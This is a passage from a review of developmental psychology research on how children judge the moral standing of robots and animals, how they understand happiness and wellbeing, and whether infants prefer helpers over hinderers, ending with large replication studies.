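Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. To pass, a child had to say that the treatment was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or the robot's welfare. Only 31% passed for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person. Nearly everyone thought it wrong to shut a person in a closet, so the test misses some real moral concern for people and probably does for robots too.

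Most children's concern for Robovie did not extend to its freedom. Only 11% said a person should not be allowed to sell it, and 33% thought it should be allowed to vote. But when the interviewer described aliens arriving on an Earth where only robots were left, 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79% said it would be wrong to crush it. Kahn and colleagues invented this story to remove human interests from the question. It may also have introduced a new objection, since children could think the aliens were taking something that wasn't theirs.

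Every child saw the robot protest, so we can't tell how many would have objected if it had not protested. The study also included no adults, and Kahn and colleagues point out that fifteen-year-olds might be more sceptical about robots than people who are older or younger.

### Boys, robots, bears and rocks

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) compared children with adults in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*. In their first two experiments, 116 children aged four to thirteen and 156 adults heard that a boy called Matt had pushed Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. Depending on the participant, Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Participants rated how much this hurt Drew, and how much Drew could feel things like fear and hunger. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

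| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew can feel: children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Drew can feel: adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| It hurt Drew: children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| It hurt Drew: adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Adults thought the robot was no more able to feel than the bear, but fairly able to think, plan and remember. They wanted to punish Matt almost as much for hurting the robot as for hurting the boy (about 0.4 points less). Adults may dislike someone who attacks a robot even if they don't think it can suffer, so a wish to punish him is poor evidence that the robot has moral standing.

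In the third experiment, the researchers therefore asked 148 children aged five to ten whether what Matt did was okay. Children thought it somewhat more acceptable to hurt the robot than the boy, and this difference grew with age. Those who thought Drew could feel were more likely to object. Beliefs about whether Drew could feel predicted children's answers better than beliefs about whether he could control himself or tell right from wrong.

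In the last experiment, 151 children could share four tokens, worth a prize, with a boy, a robot, a bear or a rock. On average they gave about as much to the robot and the bear as to the boy. Older children gave less to everything except the boy. But some children also gave tokens to the rock, so giving to the robot may not be a sign of moral concern. The children chose in front of an experimenter, so they may have wanted to look generous, or they may have been playing along.

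Kahn and colleagues describe some evidence that children are not just pretending when they say a robot can feel. Rachel Severson, who also worked on the closet study, asked children aged seven and ten about a robot dinosaur. When children said it could feel, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. They admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about the robot.

Children also consider how a robot has behaved. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, preschoolers judged whether it was right to save a human or robot at another's expense. They rated saving a well-behaved robot about as highly as saving a well-behaved human. They preferred the human only when both had behaved badly, perhaps because they thought humans deserve some protection even after behaving badly.

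### Do children go by minds?

Children might give moral standing to whatever they think has a mind. If so, their views about who matters should change with age only when their views about minds change. People from different cultures should also disagree about an animal's moral standing only when they disagree about its mind.

The results for robots fit this well, since older children attribute less feeling to robots and object less when someone hurts one. The results for animals do not fit, because in the boat study children and adults made very different choices even though the two groups gave similar ratings for how smart humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel pain, sadness and fear. Children who saw a bigger gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more, but beliefs about feelings made no reliable difference.

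*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly with 152 children aged six to ten and 155 adults in the United States and Spain. Participants heard a story in which magical snow had made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all of them felt pain and emotions equally. They then chose whom to save from the sinking boats. In both countries, children were less likely than adults to favour humans, even over monkeys that were just as clever. American adults also tended to save the cleverer of two humans or two monkeys, but American children showed no such preference. So the gap between children and adults can't come only from beliefs about animals' intelligence.

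Talking devices provide another counterexample. The children in Teresa Flanagan's study thought Alexa had more thoughts and emotions than the Roomba, but according to Neuroscience News, they said people shouldn't yell at or harm either. Eight of the 90 children who met Robovie gave it high moral standing but doubted that it had much of a mental or social life.

Even for robots, children's moral judgments may shape their beliefs about minds, rather than the reverse. An older child who has learned that robots don't matter may conclude that they can't feel, much as adults play down the minds of the animals they eat. Researchers could test this by showing children the same robot and telling half that it feels pain and half that it only detects damage. If beliefs about minds shape moral judgments, the two groups should differ on whether it is all right to hit the robot.

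### Or by what adults teach them?

Children might instead learn from adults which kinds of being matter morally. If so, they would favour humans more as they learned how adults use animals, and children in different cultures would differ in which beings they thought mattered. Wilks and Caviola prefer this explanation for the strong bias they found in adults. They suggest that children in rich cities mostly meet animals as pets and storybook characters, and learn about slaughterhouses and laboratories later.

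This would explain why nine-year-olds chose much as five-year-olds did but adults chose so differently. It would also explain why children already valued pigs less than dogs, although the two animals are similar in size and intelligence. However, Neldner and colleagues found that the gap between pets and food animals shrank between the ages of four and ten, although it remained large. If children were steadily learning that some animals are food, the gap should have grown. Learning that humans come first may be separate from learning which animals are for eating.

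There is little evidence so far on whether culture affects these judgments. The Spanish and American results were similar, even though bullfighting and eating ham are part of Spanish culture, and Caviola and colleagues cite a Polish study that also found that children value animals more than adults do. These countries may be too similar for the comparison to show much, because city children in all three seldom see an animal killed.

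### Or by who is familiar and like them?

Family, friends and pets rank high in the circle study, which suggests that children respond to similarity or familiarity. If similarity alone mattered, children of every age and culture would put humans before dogs, but more than a quarter saved one dog over one person.

Familiarity explains children's choices better. When choosing between humans and dogs, children who regularly spent time with dogs leaned towards the dogs (a score of −2.3), while other children leaned towards the humans (2.4). The smaller group who answered for Mr. X showed a gap in the same direction, but it could have been chance. Familiarity could also explain why children stood up for a robot after 15 minutes of games. However, children who knew dogs may have learned to value animals in general at home, rather than become attached to one species. Families who value animals are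 more likely to get a dog, and in the larger group, children who knew dogs also favoured humans over pigs less than other children did.

Studying farm children would help to separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of what adults teach. Farm children know pigs well, but they also learn early that the pigs are raised for food. They should value pigs more than city children do if familiarity matters more, and less if teaching does. Researchers would have to ask whether each child had fed and named the pigs or only lived near them.

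For now, teaching best explains why adults favour humans so much more than children do, and beliefs about feelings best explain whether children think robots matter morally. Familiarity seems mainly to explain differences between children of the same age.

### Who took part

Most of these children lived in the United States, Canada, Australia or Europe, and those whose background researchers recorded were mostly white. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, 2026) is the widest survey, with 1,025 children and adolescents aged four to seventeen and 190 adults. Participants generally believed that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they denied that animals think as humans do. This belief appeared early and stayed stable with age. Views about whether animals feel as humans do varied more. The survey was about minds, so we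 can't infer from it whether children in these places would save a dog before a person.

None of the studies of moral standing followed the same children as they grew up. In the boat study, older adults favoured humans over dogs more than younger adults did. People may become more partial to humans as they age, or those born earlier may have grown up with harsher attitudes to animals. If the latter is true, some of today's children might keep their concern for animals as adults. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same children the boat choices at eight, twelve, sixteen and twenty, and recording when they learn how people use animals and whether they change what they eat.

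## What children think happiness and wellbeing are

A child who wants to save a dog from a sinking boat doesn't need a theory of what is good for dogs, because drowning is bad for any dog. She needs to know more about what is good for her little brother when he asks for a fifth pancake, because he wants it and will enjoy it, but it may give him a stomach ache.

Children connect what people want with how they feel before they can talk. They seem to take longer to distinguish either of these from what is good for a person, and researchers have studied that distinction much less.

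### Wanting things and feeling good

In *Being good and feeling good*, Yang (2024) describes a study in which eleven-month-olds expected a character to be happy when its friend managed to jump over a wall, but not when its rival did. Infants who only linked success with cheerful behaviour would have expected the character to be happy both times.

Infants of this age may still assume that everyone likes the same things. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested this with 159 children aged fourteen or eighteen months, who tasted crackers from one bowl and raw broccoli from another. An experimenter then tried both foods. For about half the children, she acted delighted with the crackers, which most toddlers like, and disgusted by the broccoli. For the rest, she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some.

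Fourteen-month-olds gave the experimenter whichever food they preferred themselves. Eighteen-month-olds gave her the one she had liked, even if it was the broccoli. Her hand didn't point to either bowl, so they must have used her earlier reaction to the food. *Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) cites two later studies that also suggest a change between fourteen and eighteen months. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) agree that many experiments suggest children come to understand desires in their second year, but say that other evidence conflicts with this.

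An eighteen-month-old might pass the broccoli without understanding desire as adults do. Schuenemann and colleagues (2022) describe a long dispute about when children gain that understanding. Some psychologists think children understand desires well before they understand beliefs. Others think children come to see both as subjective at the same time, at about four if the marble test is a good guide. Until then, a toddler might think of the woman getting broccoli as simply a good thing to happen, much as it is good for a plant to get water. A child who thought this way couldn't separate what people want from what is good for them, and should be baffled when two people want things that can't both happen. Yang cites a 2007 study in which three-year-olds did understand that two people's desires can be incompatible, which is earlier than the second view would predict.

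Before they turn three, children can also predict feelings from desires. Repacholi and Gopnik describe a 1990 study by Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley, who told stories to children with an average age of two years and ten months. The children understood that a boy who doesn't get what he wants will be unhappy.

Older children learn that satisfying a desire has a limited effect on happiness. In studies Yang reviews, children aged five and over expected both desires and happiness to be short-lived. Between five and eight, they increasingly expected getting more of something to please a person who had little of it more than one who had plenty.

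### The happy wrongdoer

If children think happiness is getting what you want, they should expect successful thieves to be happy, and many young children do. When asked about a boy who pushes another child off a swing because he wants a turn, children under about seven tend to say he feels good, while older children and adults tend to say he has mixed feelings. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer effect. According to *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a systematic review, children typically begin at six or seven to expect wrongdoers to feel sad, ashamed or guilty.

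Children may expect to feel good after doing something they think is wrong. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, researchers read children four stories, in which someone steals chocolate, pushes another child off a swing, won't share a pencil or doesn't help a child who has fallen. The children said this was not okay in 99% of their answers. The researchers then asked how they would feel if they had done it themselves. 42% of the answers were positive, such as "happy" or "good", 40% were negative, and the rest were neither.

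Many of these children knew it was wrong and still expected to feel fine. They may have been right about how they would feel at first. Older children may mention guilt because they understand it better, or because they have learned that adults like to hear about it.

Yang mentions other research that fits the idea that young children tie happiness to pleasure. Children under twelve tend to say that happiness comes from enjoyable activities. They know that parents and teachers value good marks and good behaviour, but are less likely to see these as direct sources of happiness.

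### Nice Mike and mean Tom

Yang, Knobe and Dunham, in *Happiness is From the Soul* (2021), expected young children to judge happiness by feelings alone, and older children to also consider whether the person was good.

In their first study, an experimenter told 30 American children aged four to nine about three characters. Peter likes toys and chocolate, gets what he wants and feels really good most of the time. Mike feels just as good, and he shares his toys and helps other children. Tom feels just as good too, but he steals toys and hits people. All three go to bed every night feeling that they have had mostly good feelings that day. (Girls heard the same stories about girls.) The children rated how happy each character was, from 1 for "really not happy" to 4 for "really happy". Sixty adults rated grown-up versions of the characters online. The average ratings were as follows:

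| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Peter, neither nice nor mean | 3.93 | 3.70 |
| Mike, nice | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Tom, mean | 2.10 | 2.13 |

Yang and colleagues then tested another 30 children and estimated the gap between Mike and Tom at about 1.5 points across all 60. Among the four- to six-year-olds it was 1.7 points, so even the youngest children took Tom's behaviour into account. Kindness made no difference to Mike's score compared with Peter's, but Peter's was already so close to the top of the scale that Mike's could hardly have been higher.

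The second study tested whether children simply rate a mean boy lower on everything. It presented Mike and Tom as fast runners who win every race at school. Another 30 children rated Tom almost as fast (3.53) as Mike (3.67), and adults didn't distinguish between them either, so children are unlikely to be rating Tom lower on everything. But when a boy wins every race, his happiness is much easier to doubt than his speed. A better comparison would be with another trait that nobody can see directly, such as a good imagination. Yang and colleagues accept that moral judgments may also affect other traits that lack an objective standard.

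In the next two studies, participants judged who was happier, a good person who feels bad or a bad person who feels good. Mike spends most of his time helping children in hospital and feels sad for them, while Tom steals things and enjoys playing with them. For comparison, children in the third study also heard about a fast boy who misses the sights as he hurries past and a slow boy who enjoys them. The fourth study had 120 children and 120 adults, and its analysis plan was fixed in advance. In this version Tom steals "without being caught", so that nobody would assume he had been punished, and the comparison story is about a clever boy who finds everything boring and a less clever boy who finds everything interesting. The table gives the share of participants who thought the character with more good feelings was happier.

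| Character with more good feelings | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rather than nice (third study) | 25% | 35% |
| Slow rather than fast (third study) | 84% | 83% |
| Mean rather than nice (fourth study) | 23% | 28% |
| Less clever rather than clever (fourth study) | 73% | 90% |

Most children therefore went by feelings unless one of the boys was mean. They didn't treat just any admirable quality as part of happiness, or the clever boy would have done better. This fits a prediction that Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues made in *Authentic Happiness and the Moral True Self*, their plan for the wider research project. They contrast an Aristotelian view, on which excellence of any kind contributes to happiness, with a Stoic view, on which only moral excellence does, and they expected ordinary people to hold the Stoic view. They also predicted that children would first come to think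 of the self in moral terms, which would lead them to connect happiness with goodness. The five studies didn't test this second prediction.

Adults don't seem to teach children this connection openly. When Yang and colleagues asked 100 other adults to explain happiness to a child, most talked only about feelings. Yang and colleagues suggest that children may get a hint from the word "good", which English speakers use both for a good person and for feeling good. They also suggest that "happy" may work like "scientist". People call a professor a scientist because she runs experiments, but they may also say she isn't truly a scientist if she doesn't care about the truth. On this view, children need only learn that happiness is the sort of concept that has both a descriptive side and an ideal.

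### Two Mandarin words

English speakers use "happy" for a passing mood and for a whole life, which might explain why morality affects their answers. Mandarin has two words, *gao xing*, which describes feelings, and *kuai le*, which can also describe a life. The idea of comparing them came from Yang's bilingual three-year-old son, who answered "*gao xing*" when someone asked him what happiness was.

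The fifth study gave versions of the stories to 421 Chinese adults, about half of whom answered with each word. Tom's behaviour mattered about equally for both words, although Yang and colleagues had predicted that it would matter more for *kuai le*. On the four-point scale, participants rated the mean character at 2.53 and the nice one at 3.47. When they had to choose, only 33% said the mean character with more good feelings was happier.

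Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't depend on how English speakers use "happy". They also think it reflects something fundamental about human thought. That is a lot to infer from two countries, especially since the Chinese participants were all adults, mostly from major cities.

The result also raises a problem for the comparison with "scientist". If people lower their ratings of Tom just as much when the word refers only to feelings, they may be doubting that he feels as good as the story says, rather than applying a moral ideal of happiness.

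### Comparing the questions

A four-year-old wouldn't be contradicting herself if she said that the boy who took the swing is happy and that Tom, who is mean every day, isn't. She would be judging how the boy feels just after getting something he wanted, and what sort of life Tom has.

The word "happy" can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have used it in both kinds of study. In the study of bullies, children who gave no clear answer about their feelings had to say whether they would feel "happy or not happy". The stories differ more than the wording does, since a story about a swing covers one act, while Yang and colleagues described a person's settled character.

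The instructions may also have affected the children's answers. In a pilot study, some older children weren't sure whether they were being asked for their own opinion or their memory of the story. The experimenter therefore explained that she wanted to know what they thought about the characters, and wasn't testing their memory of how the characters "think about themselves". This could suggest to a child that Tom is mistaken about himself.

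Some evidence suggests that the children distinguished happiness from good feelings. In the third study, they had to say which boy had more good feelings before choosing the happier one. Most correctly named Tom, and most then said that Mike was happier. But the experimenter had asked for an answer "based on what I just told you", so the children may have repeated the story without believing it.

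Researchers could test this by telling some children that Tom pushed a boy off a swing once and others that he does it every day, then asking half of each group how Tom feels right now and the other half whether he is a happy boy. If four-year-olds say that even the Tom who does it every day feels good right now but isn't a happy boy, they distinguish feeling good from being happy, where psychologists have often assumed they have a single concept. If their answers depend on the story but not on the question, they may be reasoning about how having a bad character affects a person's feelings.

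### Do adults think that bad people can be happy?

In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues told 203 American adults about someone who nearly always feels good and is very satisfied with life. Some participants read that this person led a good life, and others that the person led a bad one. Half rated the statement that the person "is happy" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the bad person scored lower (5.87) than the good one (6.59). The others rated whether the person "feels good", and the scores were almost the same (6.57 for the bad person and 6.60 for the good one). So these adults rated the bad person as less happy, even though they accepted that the person felt good.

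Phillips and colleagues think that people use being morally good as a criterion for happiness, not just as a clue to how someone feels. They compared morality with advantages such as wealth or a comfortable job. When the descriptions left out the characters' feelings, participants rated people with such advantages much happier than people without them (5.76 against 2.57). This gap almost disappeared once participants knew that everyone felt good (6.49 against 6.20), apparently because they no longer had to infer misery from poverty. But participants still rated good people much happier than bad people, even when they knew that both felt good (6.29 against 4.93).

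Phillips and colleagues also found that participants rated a violent white supremacist as happier (5.74) than a shallow person who lies and uses others to get ahead (5.23). If wickedness in itself lowered the ratings, the white supremacist should have come last. The researchers suggest that people may care about whether a life has a deeper meaning, which they could see in a life devoted to a terrible cause.

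In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) think most people don't consider morality when judging how happy someone is. They re-examined an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which each participant rated the happiness of both a good person and a bad one. About 67% rated the two as equally happy. The average gap of 0.85 points must therefore have come from the remaining third, who would have rated the bad person about 2.6 points lower on average.

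Many of that third explained their answers by saying the bad person must be mentally ill or secretly miserable. The stories encouraged this, since one was about a man who abused his niece and another about a janitor who stole to buy alcohol. When the bad person was a nurse who poisoned children, about 80% rated her just as happy as a nurse who helped children.

Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote stories about people whose cruelty was normal where they lived. One story compared a slave owner in the American South in the early 1800s with a doctor. Both were cheerful, had close families and slept well. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters as equally happy. When Kneer and Haybron asked outright whether calling someone happy also means calling them morally good, about four in five said no.

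In the study of Mike and Tom, at least half of the 60 children must have rated Tom lower than Mike, so a minority could not have produced the whole effect. The average gap was 1.5 points on a four-point scale, where nobody could rate Tom more than three points below Mike. About half of the American adults who heard about Tom must also have rated him lower. The stories probably explain the difference from Kneer and Haybron's results better than age does.

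Tom hits other children and steals from them, the kind of wrongdoing that Kneer and Haybron expect people to link with inner trouble. Yang and colleagues reply that four-year-olds haven't had enough experience to learn that bad people feel bad deep down. But most four-year-olds have seen what happens to a child who hits, and may think nobody will want to play with Tom.

Young children count Tom's behaviour against his happiness, but we don't yet know why. Testing them with a children's version of the slave owner story would help. Tom could be popular at his own school, sleep well and be mean only to children from another school, whom all his friends treat the same way. If children still said that he wasn't happy, it would be more plausible that goodness is part of their idea of happiness.

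### What is good for someone

Even if children moralise happiness, they may not have a concept of wellbeing. As Kneer and Haybron point out, when philosophers since Plato have asked whether the wicked can be happy, they have mostly meant whether wickedness is bad for the wicked. Yang and colleagues didn't ask children whether Tom's life was going well for him. A child who calls him unhappy could mean that his life is going badly for him, that he must be lonely, or that he doesn't deserve to be happy.

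Children's views about overindulgence bear on wellbeing more directly, because overindulgence harms only the person enjoying it. In a 2023 study that Yang summarises, Chen, Harris and Yang asked children aged five to ten about activities that are harmless in moderation and harmful in excess, such as eating sweets. The children imagined doing as much of the activity as they liked, and expected to be less happy if that amount was harmful and forbidden than if it was harmless and allowed. They said the same about another child.

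So five-year-olds don't think that people are happy whenever they do what they enjoy. But because the harmful amount was also forbidden, we can't tell whether the children were thinking of the stomach ache or of their parents. Researchers could test these explanations separately by telling children about a boy whose grandmother lets him eat sweets until he is ill, and a girl whose aunt forbids a harmless second biscuit. Children who care about what is good for people should worry more about the boy.

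How children respond to requests for help may be better evidence of how they understand wellbeing than what they say about happiness. In 2013, the psychologists Alia Martin and Kristina Olson reported that three-year-olds don't always hand over what a person asks for. For example, children often gave an adult who wanted to pour water an intact cup when she had asked for one they could see was broken. They were more willing to give her the broken cup when it would work for her purpose. Psychologists call it paternalistic helping when someone overrides a request for the other person's benefit.

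These three-year-olds distinguished what the adult asked for from what she was trying to do. That requires more than passing someone the broccoli, where a toddler only has to give her what she likes. But the children were still helping the adult do what she wanted, and she would have asked for the uncracked cup herself if she had noticed the crack. A child can work this out without any idea of what is good for people.

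In a 2016 study by Martin, Lin and Olson, someone asked five-year-olds for chocolate that the children knew would make that person sick. The children tended to give fruit snacks instead. They were less willing to override the request when the alternative was carrots, so they seem to have weighed the harm from the chocolate against the person's disappointment rather than followed a rule about unhealthy food.

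This is the best evidence so far that children distinguish what someone wants from what is good for that person, because the person wants the chocolate and knows what it is. But a child could refuse to give it by thinking only about feelings, since being sick feels awful and the pleasure of chocolate doesn't last. That child would understand wellbeing as feeling good over time. This idea would be enough for most decisions about food, but many adults think that some things are bad for us even if they never make us feel bad.

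To find out whether children think so too, a researcher could tell them about two girls who enjoy every day at school equally. One has good friends. The other's friends make fun of her when she isn't there, and she will never find out. The researcher would ask whether each girl feels happy, whether things are going well for her, and which girl the child would want her sister to be. A child who thinks both feel happy but wants her sister to be the first girl probably has an idea of wellbeing that goes beyond feelings. The child might only dislike the mean friends, though, so the researcher should add a second pair in which the friends are just as mean, but to someone else.

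### Learning the words

A simpler explanation for children's answers about Tom may be that "happy" doesn't mean to them what it means to adults. The psychologists Sherri Widen and James Russell have found that children acquire emotion categories gradually, starting with something like feeling good and feeling bad. Only later do they separate anger, sadness and fear, and later still emotions such as disgust. "Happy" is among the first words they use for feelings, and for some time they have few others to choose from. A four-year-old with no other word for doing well may use "happy" to mean that, and refuse to call Tom happy because nothing about him seems good.

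Yang and colleagues found no reliable change between the ages of four and nine in children's tendency to rate Tom as less happy, and adults gave similar answers. If this tendency came only from children using "happy" too broadly, it should disappear as they learn more words. Children also didn't call the clever boy happier, though we might expect them to if "happy" meant "good" in every sense. The broad meaning of the word may still add to the effect in the youngest children.

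Katie Hoemann, Fei Xu and Lisa Feldman Barrett gave words a larger role in 2019, when they proposed that children form emotion concepts partly by hearing people use the same word in situations that look and feel quite different. A girl may hear that she is happy when she shrieks on a slide, when she lies quietly in her father's lap and when her grandmother arrives. These situations have nothing visible in common, so hearing the same word encourages her to look for something else they share. This resembles the finding that seven-month-olds look for what objects have in common when they hear one name for all of them.

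Feelings are harder to label than objects, because a parent can't point at contentment and may guess wrongly what a child feels. Widen and Russell have also found that for social emotions such as embarrassment, children rely more on causes and consequences than on facial expressions, so they may learn many of these concepts from stories about what happened and what people did next. Studying Mandarin-speaking children would be a good way to test how much the words matter. If words shape the concept, children who have learned how adults use *kuai le* and *gao xing* might judge Tom differently depending on which word they were asked about, even though the adults in the fifth study didn't.

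Children might learn the phrases "good for you" and "bad for you" as placeholders for wellbeing, before they fully understand them, much as they learn the count list before they understand number. As another test, researchers could record how often parents of three-year-olds use these phrases, and whether they add a reason ("it'll make your tummy hurt") or just use them to say no. Two years later, they could give the children the choice between chocolate and fruit snacks. If hearing reasons helps children form the concept, those who heard more of them should be more willing to withhold the chocolate, even after controlling for how much their parents talk in general. Researchers could also ask a randomly chosen group of parents to give reasons more often, to see whether the explanations themselves make the difference.

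## Whether infants care about others being helped or hurt

The five-year-olds who gave someone fruit snacks instead of chocolate that would make her sick seemed to care how she would feel. But by that age, children have been comforted and taught to be kind for years, so they may have learned to care. Some psychologists think this concern begins much earlier, and that babies favour those who help others long before anyone can explain helping to them. Much of the argument is about a 2007 experiment with wooden blocks and a toy hill.

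### The climber on the hill

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, tested twelve infants aged about six months and sixteen aged about ten months. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched the climber, a red disc with large plastic eyes, at the foot of a hill. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, reports that the climber went easily up a gentle slope to a landing and wiggled there. It then tried a steeper slope, getting a third of the way up before coming back down, and got two-thirds of the way on its second attempt. It slowed as it rose and sped up as it fell, as if struggling against gravity, and its pupils pointed uphill the whole time.

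In some shows, on the climber's third attempt, a second block came up from below and bumped it twice, pushing it to the top, where it bounced up and down as though pleased. In the others, a third block came from above and bumped the climber down twice, and it rolled end over end to the bottom. The infants watched the two shows in turn until they lost interest. An experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer. All twelve of the younger infants and fourteen of the sixteen older ones reached for the helper.

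To check whether infants simply like things that push upwards, Hamlin and her colleagues removed the climber's eyes and never let it move by itself, so that it was just a lump of wood. One block pushed it up the hill and another pushed it down. Only ten of 24 new infants chose the block that pushed up. In a third experiment, infants chose between a neutral block, which travelled the same path without touching the climber, and either the helper or the hinderer. At both ages, seven out of eight infants chose the helper over the neutral block, and seven out of eight chose the neutral block over the hinderer. The infants therefore seemed both to like the helper and to dislike the hinderer.

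The experimenters also tested whether infants expected the climber to prefer the helper, as they did themselves. Ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber moved next to the hinderer (5.0 seconds) than when it moved next to the helper (3.8 seconds), but six-month-olds showed no reliable difference. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants evaluate others before they can work out how someone else evaluates those same individuals. But six-month-olds who don't expect the climber to prefer its helper may not have understood that the climber was getting help, in which case they chose the helper for some other reason.

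Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) report in *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions* that twelve-month-olds expected the circle to approach a block that had helped it up the hill, but had no clear expectation if the block had tried to help and failed. This result fits poorly with other experiments by Hamlin, in which infants' own choices already depended on what a character was trying to do.

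Hamlin and colleagues saw their results as support for the view that the capacity to evaluate others is "universal and unlearned". They had good reason to think the choices resembled moral judgments, since the infants had never seen these blocks before and gained nothing from what the blocks did. But every infant came from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, so the results are weak evidence that the capacity is universal. Adults had also fed, lifted and soothed even the youngest infants several times a day for half a year, and the infants could have learned to like helpers from that experience.

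### Was it the bouncing?

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, also noticed that in the videos of the show, the climber collided with both the helper and the hinderer but bounced only after it was helped. Infants may dislike the collisions and enjoy the bouncing, so they could prefer the helper because it reminds them of the bouncing.

They first removed the bounce and offered eight ten-month-olds a choice between the helper and a neutral block. Seven took the neutral block, although the helper had still pushed the climber to the top. They then varied when the climber bounced. Infants who saw it bounce only at the bottom of the hill, after the hinderer had pushed it down, mostly chose the hinderer.

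Hamlin and colleagues replied that the climber in these shows had no obvious goal. Its loose pupils rolled downhill when it was on a slope. It moved at the same speed in both directions, kept rising between the helper's bumps, and started down before the hinderer had touched it. Because the climber did not seem to want to climb, pushing it up would not look like help. In 2015 Hamlin tested this explanation with 98 infants aged six to eleven months, using videos of both original shows and two new ones. The table shows her results beside those of Scarf and colleagues.

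| Experiment | Climber's eyes | When the climber bounced | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Loose | After help | 12 of 16 |
| 2012 | Loose | After hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| 2012 | Loose | After both | 8 of 16 |
| 2015, original show | Fixed uphill | After help | 20 of 24 |
| 2015, the 2012 show | Loose | After help | 9 of 24 |
| 2015, new show | Fixed uphill | Never | 19 of 25 |
| 2015, new show | Loose | After help | 12 of 25 |

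In Hamlin's laboratory, infants preferred the helper when the climber looked uphill, whether or not the climber bounced. When the climber's eyes were loose, infants had no preference, even though it bounced after getting help. This is good evidence that bouncing doesn't explain her results, and it fits the idea that infants have to recognize a goal before they can recognize help with it.

Hamlin's explanation doesn't account for what Scarf and colleagues found. She proposed that infants who couldn't make out a goal chose by the bouncing instead. If so, most infants who saw the loose-eyed climber in her laboratory should also have chosen the helper, because the climber bounced after being helped. Only 21 of 49 did. Among infants who saw the same show, 12 of 16 chose the helper in New Zealand and 9 of 24 did in Canada. Neither theory predicts both results, but with groups this small, one or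 both may have been due to chance.

### Thirty-seven laboratories

The ManyBabies network, including Hamlin, tried to settle the question with far more infants. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 met the inclusion criteria. They fixed their plan in advance and ran the study in 37 laboratories on five continents. Some infants saw the climber, and others saw blocks push a lifeless object up or down the hill.

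Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper, compared with 93% in the original experiment. Of those who saw the lifeless object, 55.9% chose the block that pushed it up. If about half of the 567 infants were in each group, the 95% intervals are roughly 44% to 55% for the climber and 50% to 62% for the object. Neither share differed reliably from chance. The two shares did not differ reliably from each other either, and the small difference between them was in the opposite direction from what a preference for helping would produce.

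The team left out 451 infants, or 44% of those tested. This is a lot, but infants often cry, look away or refuse to choose, and Hamlin's 2015 experiments lost 53 of 151 (35%). The losses would have hidden a strong preference only if the infants who stayed in liked helpers less than those who were left out. That seems unlikely, because the infants who stayed in had watched the show and made a choice.

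According to *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025), the correction clarifies a statistical detail and changes none of the conclusions. The detail concerns a comparison between infants who had lost interest in the show before they chose and those who had not. This matters a little because infants who are still absorbed in a show may not have taken it all in. The corrected analysis found no effect of this difference, but the data were only 1.7 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The study therefore can't rule out that infants who have watched long enough choose differently.

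Lucca and colleagues conclude that infants' preference for helpers over hinderers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. These possibilities have different consequences for the claim that humans have an innate moral sense.

The result is just about compatible with a real but weak preference, with 55% of infants choosing the helper. It would take about 780 infants in a single condition to have an 80% chance of detecting such a preference, so the original experiment, with 28 infants, could have found it only by luck. A preference this weak could still be innate, but it would be a poor guide to whom to trust, and researchers would have trouble distinguishing it from an equally weak preference for things that push upwards.

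If infants have no preference in this task, the hill experiment no longer supports an innate moral sense, but it doesn't refute one either. Infants may care about helping but fail to recognise it when two blocks bump into each other. A follow-up study could first check which infants expect the climber to keep heading for the top, and then analyse only those infants' choices. If they also chose at random, it would be much harder to explain the result by saying that infants didn't understand the show.

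The preference may instead appear after ten and a half months. A trait can be innate and appear late, as adult teeth do. However, the main reason for calling this preference unlearned was that infants seemed to have it so early, and a two-year-old has had far more chances to learn that helpers are nice to have around. The preference would also have to appear well after ten and a half months. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill show with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly half of their 32 infants chose the helper.

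### Evidence from other tests

Before the large study, most researchers would have cited a 2018 meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian, which pooled the results of many experiments and found that about two in three infants chose the character who behaved well. That share is well above the range consistent with Lucca and colleagues' data on the hill show. Many of the pooled experiments came from Hamlin and her collaborators, and most were small. Small studies with dull results often stay unpublished, so an average of published ones tends to be too high. But the pooled studies also used other shows, some of which infants may understand better than the hill show.

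Hamlin and Wynn introduced two other shows in 2011. One was the box with a toy inside. In the other, a puppet playing with a ball drops it, and either a second puppet gives it back or a third runs off with it. Infants preferred the helper in both shows. When Salvadori and colleagues tried the box show twice, with different experimenters each time, the infants' choices did not differ reliably from chance. *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* describes experiments in which infants of nine and fourteen months also showed no preference for helpers.

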